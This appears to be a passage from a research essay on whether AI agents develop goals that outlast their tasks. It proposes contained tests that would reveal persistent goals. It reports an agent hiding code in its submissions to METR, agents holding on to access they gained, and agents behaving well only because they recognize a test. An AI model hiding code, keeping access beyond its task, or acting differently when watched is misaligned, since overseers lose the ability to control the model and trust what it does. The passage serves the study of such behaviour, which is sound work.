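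If one agent stops and another continues from the messages it left, a project can outlast every agent that works on it. The goal then persists in the shared record, much as a company's five-year plan persists in its budgets and contracts.

Other agents have been less persistent than one would expect from Soares's argument. The code that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in its submissions to METR served only the task it was working on. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent returned reliably to small targets, such as repairing a crashed machine, but abandoned its main search with most of its time left. Either the link between long tasks and wanting is weaker than Soares thinks, or these agents were not yet good enough at long tasks for it to appear. The second explanation is plausible because the agents' papers were rejected.

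Researchers could look for lasting goals more directly by changing an agent's situation partway through a contained test:

- They could tell the agent that its score no longer counts. If it was pursuing the score, it should stop trying to learn about the scorer.
- They could give it an unrelated task and leave it with whatever access it had gained. If its goal belonged to the old task, it should use that access only where it helps with the new one.
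- They could make keeping the access costly, so that the agent would do worse on the new task if it held on to it.

An agent that recognized that it was being tested could behave well in all three cases, as Cohen warns. But if the agent accepted a lower score on the new task to keep access that was useful only for the old one, that would be strong evidence that a goal had persisted after its task ended.
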